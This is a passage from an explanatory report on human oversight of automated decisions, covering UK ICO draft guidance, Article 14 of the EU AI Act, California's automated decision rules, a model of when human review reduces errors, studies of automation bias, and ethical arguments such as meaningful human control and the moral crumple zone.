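- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
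- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and must review each decision before the organisation applies it. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Neither does entering the data. An auditor who samples past cases and a controller who sets limits may do useful work, but neither removes a decision from the scope of Articles 22A to 22D.

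In the draft's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. By contrast, the draft treats a decision as solely automated when a bank's software decides from a customer's profile whether to raise a credit limit and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The draft also gives approving a benefit as an example of a legal effect, so the welfare office would owe the safeguards to people whose claims it grants automatically, which matters most to claimants who receive too little.

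The ICO's test differs slightly from the causal test for a human-in-the-loop. The caseworker who can pull rejections until the letters go out at five o'clock is a controller under the causal test, but if she reads every rejection, she appears to meet all five of the ICO's criteria. If she reads only half of them one day, the other half are solely automated decisions. Requiring approval for each rejection is safer for the office because an unread case cannot then lead to an unlawful decision by default.

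The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO's overview page, keeps the old guidance available until the new version is final. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, the ICO described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The five criteria are therefore the regulator's current view and could change.

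A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow, and the ICO will use evidence about AI agents for it. The ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

### Employers who thought they had a person in the process

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on hiring, on the same day as the draft guidance. It had gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The main finding was that many of the employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions and needed more safeguards than they appeared to have.

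Many of these employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy. The mistake is easy to make because a manager still chooses whom to hire. But if the manager interviews only the top fifty of a thousand applicants ranked by software, the software may have rejected the other 950 on its own. The ICO also wants an employer that includes meaningful human involvement at one stage of hiring to apply it to every candidate at that stage, so reading only the borderline applications would not be enough.

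The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that it did not conduct an audit or investigation. The report gives no reliable estimate of how common the problem is among employers. Those who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere, but they may also automate more than most.

The finding casts doubt on low survey figures for automated decision-making. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests that the figures are low because many systems retain some human involvement. Businesses may also be counting token involvement as meaningful, as many of the employers seem to have done. In other research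 the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. A quick look would count as a check in such a survey, though it would not meet the five criteria.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems as products, whether or not they process personal data. Some have sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices.

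Under Article 14, headed *Human Oversight*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Article lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

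| What overseers must be able to do | What the welfare office would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Figures on where the software tends to fail, and daily totals that show a sudden rise in rejections |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and warnings about cases in which the software is often wrong |
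| Interpret the output correctly | The income figure together with its source |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | A way to process a claim by hand and to undo a decision |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that returns unfinished claims to staff |

These are mostly a controller's powers. The list does not require a person to approve each output, so Article 14 on its own would allow the office to reject claims automatically while a manager watched and could step in. An auditor could also use the power to reverse an output, but the Article does not require anyone to check a sample.

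A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera system at a railway station matches a passenger to a list of banned persons, two employees must each check the match, as validators, before anyone turns the passenger away.

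The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover much of its use. However, that judgement must be made in law, so an agency cannot exempt itself for convenience.

### The new dates for Article 14

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because the technical standards and the bodies that will assess systems were not ready. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which are mostly stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

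Older systems have more time, and some may never have to comply. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep an old credit-scoring system outside Article 14 by leaving it largely unchanged, but a welfare office could not do the same after August 2030. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies to both.

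### California's definition of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to businesses, so they may cover a landlord's screening software but do not cover a public welfare office's software.

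The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Under the definition of that involvement quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This resembles the ICO's test. A reviewer who sees only a score and a green button would fail both tests, because other information matters to nearly every decision about a person.

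An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included some systems with a competent validator. The agency says in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed the definition to simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions, and dropped the risk assessment rules' passage on evaluating the need for human involvement. It may revisit both definitions.

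California requires a business that automates a significant decision to give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it worked, and in general let people opt out. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, who acts as an auditor. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2025), another law firm, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output behind the contested decision and have the authority to change that decision. The opt-out also has exceptions for some decisions about hiring, admissions, work allocation and pay.

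### A person in the decision, or a person able to correct it

Baum and Laux argue that the two EU rules require people in different positions. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the natural way to comply is to make a person part of the decision, as a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the system, which they take to mean a switch outside the decision. They consider the wording of Article 22 the weaker protection, because a caseworker who approves everything unread could satisfy it but would not satisfy Article 14.

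This is a fair criticism of the text, but regulators do not apply the text so literally. The Working Party rejected token reviews in 2017, and the UK has put the word "meaningful" into statute. The remaining difference is when the problem comes to light. Under Article 22, a regulator usually has to infer from reviewers' behaviour that their approval was a formality. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the means of oversight before anyone uses the system.

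The two-person check is harder to fit into their account. No one may act on an identification until two people have confirmed it, so both count as gates under Baum and Laux's test. Article 14 therefore calls for people inside the decision as well as outside it, at least where a mistaken identification could lead to someone's arrest.

Complying with one Article does not excuse an organisation from the other. A bank whose software refuses loans on its own needs an exception under Article 22, even if it has excellent controllers. If staff decide every loan, the bank must still be able to stop a high-risk scoring system that goes wrong. A welfare office in the EU will need a controller once Article 14 applies to its software. It will also need a validator for its decisions, unless a law authorises it to automate them. The table gives the minimum role under each rule.

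| Rule | Trigger | Minimum role | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, general rule | Decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Validator | Since 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent exception | Such a decision, if necessary for a contract or made with explicit consent | Auditor, on request | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Auditor, on request | Since 5 February 2026 |
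| UK GDPR Article 22B | Significant decision using special category data | Validator, unless a condition for automation holds | Since 5 February 2026 |
| UK police rules | Solely automated decision with a significant adverse effect, if police withhold the usual safeguards | Auditor for every such decision | Since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act Article 14 | High-risk AI system | Controller | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in products); 2 August 2030 (older systems for public authorities) |
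| AI Act Article 14, two-person check | Action based on remote biometric identification | Two validators, unless a law lifts the requirement | 2 December 2027 |
| California's rules | Significant decision by a business without human involvement | Auditor for appeals, unless the business offers an opt-out or another exception applies | 1 January 2027 |

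## Working out whether human review would reduce errors

A law can require a person to review decisions, but the review may not make them more accurate. The caseworker who reads every proposed rejection will catch some of the software's mistakes, but she will also overturn some proposals that were right. Whether her review reduces the welfare office's mistakes overall depends on how often she does each and how many mistakes the software makes.

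### The net benefit of a review

The calculation needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | Error rate: the share of the system's outputs that are wrong |
| d | Catch rate: the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects |
| f | False override rate: the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes |
| H | The harm done by a system error that nobody corrects |
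| H' | The harm done when the reviewer wrongly changes a correct output |
| c | The cost of reviewing one case |

Net benefit per case = e·d·H − (1 − e)·f·H' − c

The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, the second is the harm she adds, and the third is what her time costs. All three must be in the same unit, such as euros. For a validator, H is the whole harm of the error, but for an auditor it is only the part that a later correction can still undo.

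Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs. Both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and her time is free. For 10,000 cases, the result depends on the system's error rate:

| | Error rate 5% | Error rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 500 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 300 | 120 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 200 | 80 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes | 190 | 196 |
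| Errors with review | 390 | 276 |

The same reviewer, working just as carefully, removes a net 110 errors from the worse system's outputs but adds a net 76 to the better system's, because the better system gives her fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. If missed and introduced errors are equally harmful and review costs nothing, review breaks even when the system's error rate is f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors she catches and f is the share of correct outputs she spoils. Here that rate is about 3.2%.

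Catching more errors is not always enough to fix this. At an error rate of 2%, she would have to catch 98% of the errors to break even. Overturning fewer correct outputs would help much more. At a false override rate of 0.5%, the total would fall from 276 errors to 129, even if she still missed 80.

The two rates also tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish a signal from noise. On that view, a reviewer can catch more errors either by getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or by objecting more readily. Suppose the office warns the caseworker that the software is unreliable, and she starts catching 80% of errors but also overturns 8% of correct outputs. At an error rate of 5%, the total is 860 errors, compared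 with 500 without review.

An office that knows none of these rates can still find out whether review is helping. If all errors are equally harmful and each case has only two possible answers, review reduces errors when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. In the table, 300 of her 490 changes are right at the higher error rate, but only 120 of 316 at the lower one. To estimate this share, a second person can recheck a hundred changed cases without knowing which answer came from the software. This check doesn't count the errors the reviewer missed, so the office can't use it to work out how much better she could do.

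### When one mistake is worse than the other

Suppose the office decides that a wrong rejection, which can make a claimant lose their home, is five times as bad as a wrong grant. Suppose also that the software is wrong in 2% of its proposed rejections and 2% of its proposed grants.

Each month the caseworker reviews 1,000 proposed rejections, preventing 12 wrong rejections and creating about 20 wrong grants. This adds about eight mistakes but reduces the total harm. If a wrong grant counts as one unit of harm and a wrong rejection as five, she prevents 60 units and adds about 20. If she also reviewed the 3,000 proposed grants, she would stop 36 wrong grants and cause about 59 wrong rejections, which would prevent 36 units of harm and add about 294.

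When harms are unequal and review is free, the break-even error rate becomes f·H'/(d·H + f·H'). This rate falls to 0.7% for rejections and rises to 14.3% for grants. The office therefore has good reason to keep a validator for rejections and leave grants to an auditor.

"Five times as bad" is a judgement that colleagues may dispute, but they may not need to agree on an exact figure. At these rates, reviewing rejections reduces harm as long as a wrong rejection is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong grant, and few people who have seen an eviction would put the ratio lower than that.

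The cost of review can also determine whether it is worthwhile. With equal harms of €500 and an error rate of 5%, a review is worth €5.50 before costs. A caseworker who costs €30 an hour can therefore spend 11 minutes on each case before the review costs more than it saves.

### How often people catch a wrong suggestion

The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and it may be generous. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard grading scale. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

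Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate. The middle column implies a false override rate of nearly a fifth, which people tend to overlook when they cite the study as evidence of blind trust. At these rates, inexperienced readers would have graded about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly and very experienced readers about 71%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

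The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but weak evidence of how often it does, because the conditions were unlike those of a working clinic. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and the readings had no effect on any patient. The figures also count wrong grades, which are not the same as missed cancers.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The sample was small and the test set contained unusually many errors. Still, the result suggests that an organisation should measure its staff's catch rate when they can see the system's output, rather than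 estimate it from how well they do on their own.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received language-model advice with errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. People may be no more gullible with machines than with each other. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

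The catch rate may also fall over time. In four Polish endoscopy centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some of the difference. But an office that measured its reviewers' catch rate only before they got used to the software might be relying on an outdated figure.

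### People and AI against the better of the two

Studies of people working with AI often seem to contradict each other because they use different baselines. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know whether doctors do better with it than without it, while an organisation deciding whether to add a human reviewer needs to know whether the system does better with the reviewer than alone.

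*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, person or AI.

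The result depended heavily on who was better to start with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. If the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

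Adding people raised the number of errors from 27 to 31 in every hundred for the hotel reviews, and cut it from 27 to 10 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This seems plausible. As a cheap first test, the welfare office could have caseworkers decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's proposals, and compare their accuracy with the software's. If the caseworkers do much worse, they will probably make poor reviewers of those claims, at least on average.

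A trial with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had a similar result. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians seem to have gained little from the model's mostly correct advice, though the trial did not establish why.

Many studies in medicine are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures of a single task. In randomised trials in colonoscopy and breast screening, doctors also detected more with AI support. These findings fit with the meta-analysis, which also found that AI helps people, but they provide little evidence on whether a person helps an AI system that could do the job alone.

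The best reply to the pessimistic reading is that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the outcomes. Those conditions had an average effect of +0.12 compared with the better of person and AI alone, while the rest averaged −0.17. The gap was wider when participants also saw the AI's explanations: +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

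The evidence for this is tentative. None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, and the uncertainty ranges for the estimates with feedback include zero. But a reviewer who never finds out when she was wrong can hardly learn when to trust the system. A benefits caseworker may go years without learning of her wrong rejections, because claimants who give up don't come back to correct her. Her experience may therefore be worth less than its length suggests, unless her office shows her the outcomes of her decisions.

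### When the system and its reviewers are both biased

Some errors are visible only as a pattern across decisions. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would stop an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had added up numbers, or on how much money the applicant had paid back.

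One group decided without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, because participants followed the two systems equally. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

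Participants often went against the AI. Even when its grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They ignored enough good advice that they earned no more than people without AI, yet their choices still took on the system's bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. However, those preferences affected choices about as much without AI as with it, so overseeing the AI does not seem to have given people a new way to act on biases they already had.

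EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the study for the Commission, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is fair, but the experiment did not test people whose main job was to look for discrimination. Participants earned money by picking strong performers, and some later asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch discrimination should at least tell them so and have someone compare outcomes by group, since this kind of bias is nearly impossible to see in a single pair of applicants.

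### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Reviewing every case wastes effort on those the system almost always gets right. Many systems can attach a confidence score to each output, so an organisation can automate the cases with high scores and send the rest to a person.

Suppose the system with a 2% error rate marks 1,000 of the 10,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 120 of its 200 errors. The same reviewer catches 72 of those errors and wrongly changes about 18 correct outputs. This leaves 146 errors, compared with 200 for no review and 276 for full review, and the reviewer checks only a tenth as many cases as in full review. Reviewing only the uncertain cases reduces errors because 12% of them are wrong, well above the break-even rate of 3.2%.

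The office can therefore also use the break-even rate to decide which cases to send to a person. A case should go to a person if the AI's chance of being wrong on it is higher than that rate. The break-even rate for welfare rejections was 0.7%, so the office might send nearly all of them.

Some methods also narrow the person's choice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes one in which the system produces a set of possible answers and passes the case to a person if the set contains more than one. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from that set.

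Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested selective review in an online fact-checking experiment in 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from a database of true and false claims. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. From their accuracy at each level of AI confidence, the researchers predicted how different arrangements would perform:

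| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI if confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI if confident; otherwise people, who see its estimate | 75.1% |

In the second stage, new participants tried the arrangements that involved people, and the predictions were accurate to within 1.6 percentage points. When the AI put a statement at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had agreed with it, mainly because they overrated their knowledge. Selective review cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

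The participants were amateurs. Without AI they barely beat the 65.4% they would have scored by calling every statement true, so a trained fact-checker might add more.

### When the system is confident and wrong

Selective review fails if the confidence score does not track the errors. Suppose the 1,000 uncertain cases contain only 20 of the 200 errors, which is no better than picking cases at random. The reviewer catches 12 of those 20 errors but makes about 20 new ones, raising the total from 200 to about 208. Nobody reviews the cases containing the other 180 errors.

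The welfare office's payroll matching could easily fail in this way, because a stranger's record can look like an excellent match. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, because a system may not recognise that a case is unusual or may have no way to pass it on. One of its examples is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and so had no uncertain detection to report.

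Showing people the confident cases as well would only partly solve the problem. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was undecided about, even though the AI's mistakes would have been hardest to notice when it was certain.

Checking a random sample of confident cases gives the office some warning if the score isn't working. A sample of 500 of the 9,000 should contain about four errors if the score works as intended and about ten if it is useless. This test is rough after one month but good after a year of samples.

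### Results with newer models

Most of these experiments used systems that are now old. The meta-analysis only covers studies up to mid-2023, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o. As AI systems make fewer errors, a reviewer with the same skills has fewer to catch and may start to add more errors than they prevent.

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated this change for fact-checking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of statements correctly when it could search the web. The best arrangement would now send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The advantage of the best arrangement over full automation shrank from 2.3 percentage points with GPT-4o to almost nothing.

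Instead of running a new experiment with people, the researchers assumed that people would do as well on statements where Sol has low confidence as they had on statements where GPT-4o's confidence was equally low. Statements that still leave a stronger model with low confidence may be harder for everyone, in which case people would add even less. On the other hand, people whose jobs give them information the model lacks, such as from a phone call with the claimant, could still have an advantage that the web users checking trivia did not have.

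Measuring the error rate also gets harder as systems improve. The researchers looked at 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found the database wrong or ambiguous on 12. If that small sample is typical, more than half of Sol's apparent errors were not clearly errors. An office that used such a database to decide whether it needed reviewers could greatly overestimate the value of human review.

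Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that views of what outcome is unbiased can change, which makes it hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to a machine. The welfare office can calculate its rates with some confidence because whether a claimant's income was above the limit is a matter of fact. A company that asks whether it rejected the right job applicants must first decide what "right" means, and its figures will depend on that choice.

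### Rare and severe errors

Review can reduce harm even when it increases the number of errors, so counting errors alone can lead an organisation to remove a useful reviewer. Suppose five of the 200 errors are a hundred times as harmful as the others, perhaps because they cut off payments to people who need the money for care. The caseworker catches 117 of the 195 ordinary errors but wrongly changes 196 correct outputs. If each ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, she adds 79 units. But if she also catches three of the five severe errors, she prevents 300.

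This is a sound objection to counting errors, and the formula can accommodate it if the office works out e·d·H separately for each kind of error and adds the results. The catch rate is the difficult part, because the harm an error does is no guide to how easy it is to spot. A reviewer who catches 60% of ordinary errors may catch a much smaller share of the severe ones. If she catches only 10% of the severe errors, she prevents 50 units of harm and adds 79, so the office is worse off with her after all. In this example she needs to catch about 16% of them to break even.

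People who review cases one at a time cannot detect some severe failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out either figure, and a missed case produced no alert to review.

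In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a technician monitors the system's performance across all applicants. Someone in that role could have noticed the sepsis model's failure, provided the hospital also recorded which patients turned out to have sepsis.

The office has to measure separately how often the reviewer catches severe errors that she could in principle spot. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers test AI systems on enough hard cases and report the results by difficulty. The same advice makes sense for testing people. Five severe errors in 10,000 cases are too few to measure her catch rate reliably, even if the office finds all of them, so it has to plant invented claims that look like ordinary work and each contain a known severe error.

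Fifty planted claims give a fairly useful estimate of the caseworker's catch rate. If she catches 30, her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, well above the 16% she needs. If she catches five, it could be from about 4% to 21%, so the office needs more test cases before it can decide.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources. The resources needed for experiments are an obstacle for a regulator with thousands of systems to assess, but they are modest for a single office. At 11 minutes each, fifty planted claims take about nine hours of a caseworker's time, while reviewing a month's 1,000 rejections takes more than 180 hours.

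## Ethical reasons to keep a decision with a person

Suppose tests show that caseworkers deciding alone would get 40 of every 1,000 housing benefit claims wrong, and the software only 20. If only accuracy mattered, the welfare office should let the software decide. Anyone who still wants a person to decide needs a reason that justifies 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 claims, when some of those mistakes will make a family lose its home.

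The usual reasons are respect for the person judged, responsibility for the outcome, and discretion in unusual cases. Each supports some human involvement, but often doesn't require a person to decide every case.

### Being heard by someone who understands

The argument from respect runs as follows:

1. Anyone facing a serious decision should be able to put their side of the matter.
2. This means little unless whoever decides can understand what they say as a reason, and change the decision because of it.
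3. Only a person can understand reasons in this way.
4. A serious decision therefore needs a person who listens before it becomes final.

Of these ethical reasons, progress in AI could most weaken the claim that only a person can understand reasons. Suppose a widow writes that the wages on her record are her late husband's last pay. A current language model can read the letter, spot the mistake and propose to grant the claim, perhaps more reliably than a caseworker with sixty files to get through. If her rent is paid, she may not care about the objection that the model doesn't really understand her letter.

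A better reply is that people owe each other respect. The caseworker could be in the widow's position one day, and has to justify a refusal to her as one person to another. This argument applies however capable the software is, but it relies on a view of what people owe each other that not everyone shares.

A more serious problem is that caseworkers would fail 20 more families than the software would. Those families also deserve respect, and a hearing does little to make up for losing a home. This seems a decisive reason not to have people decide every claim. But the office could let the software decide and offer every refused claimant a person who will listen and can change the result. This would keep most of the gain in accuracy, and claimants who receive everything they asked for have nothing to dispute.

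However, a person has to hear the claimant before the harm occurs. An auditor who hears appeals is enough if the claimant can wait for the appeal, but if she would lose her home before it is heard, respecting her requires a validator.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

The argument from responsibility has a different starting point:

1. When a serious decision harms somebody, someone should answer for it by explaining it, accepting blame or putting it right.
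2. A machine cannot answer for anything, because it has nothing to lose and owes nobody an explanation.
3. People can fairly answer only for what they understood and could have changed.
4. A serious decision therefore needs a person who understands it and can change it.

When no person can be held responsible for a harm, there is a "responsibility gap". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) takes this term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Such gaps arise when a system is opaque and too many people contributed to it for anyone to trace the harm to one of them.

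However, the law often requires organisations to pay compensation even when no individual is found to be at fault. A carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes even though no engineer chose to cause a crash. The welfare office could likewise accept liability for every wrong rejection and compensate claimants quickly, which might help them more than being told a caseworker's name.

But answering for a decision involves more than compensation. A claimant may also want someone to explain why it happened and keep it from happening to others. The manager who set the software's limits may be better placed to do both than a caseworker who saw one file. The argument therefore supports having a well-informed controller at least as strongly as having a validator.

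### Meaningful human control

The debate about "meaningful human control" concerns how much understanding and power a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning. They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is their own. A person who would have stopped if given a good reason is in control, while somebody acting under hypnosis is not. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

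- The system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If those reasons changed, its behaviour would change too.
- Its outcomes can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it.

Welfare software that rejects an applicant because it counted a stranger's income fails the first condition. The money belongs to someone else, which is a good reason not to reject the applicant, but this has no effect on the software's decision. A caseworker who sees only the income figure cannot fix this, and nobody can trace the mistake to her understanding of the decision because she did not understand it.

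Automatic emergency braking can meet both conditions. The car brakes for a pedestrian, as its driver would want, and the engineers who approved the system knew where it might fail. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody has to press a button before it acts. Requiring someone to press a button doesn't guarantee control, since that person may have none.

Liu and Xu concede that the phrase has no agreed definition and is closer to a philosophy of control than to a theory people can apply directly. It is also unclear whose reasons should count. A finance ministry has reasons to reject doubtful claims quickly, while a claimant has reasons to want the benefit of the doubt. Software that responded perfectly to the ministry's reasons could still treat the claimant badly.

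### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The people whom Crootof and colleagues call "liability sponges" are in the same position.

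Chiodo and colleagues describe how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its programmers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" in turn. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Chiodo and colleagues report that the operator was held criminally and civilly liable, while the company escaped liability.

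The operator was partly to blame, because she had looked down for the last six seconds before the crash, allegedly at a phone. An attentive driver might have braked in time. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly. Operators had to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, because touching either switched off the self-driving mode. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the operator to do. The blame went to the operator rather than to the engineers, who best understood the system's weaknesses.

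One possible remedy is to involve people more deeply, so that they have real influence over the result. Chiodo and colleagues used the mathematics of computation to distinguish arrangements by how much the machine depends on human answers. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the process continue or stop it. In an "endpoint action", a person answers one question after the machine has done its work, and that answer is the output. In an "involved interaction", a person answers several questions while the machine is working, and the answers affect what it does next.

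By this classification, a caseworker who can only approve or block a rejection is a trivial monitor, even though no rejection takes effect without her approval. If the software also prompted her to identify whose payroll record it had found and to say whether a payment was a one-off, her role would count as an involved interaction.

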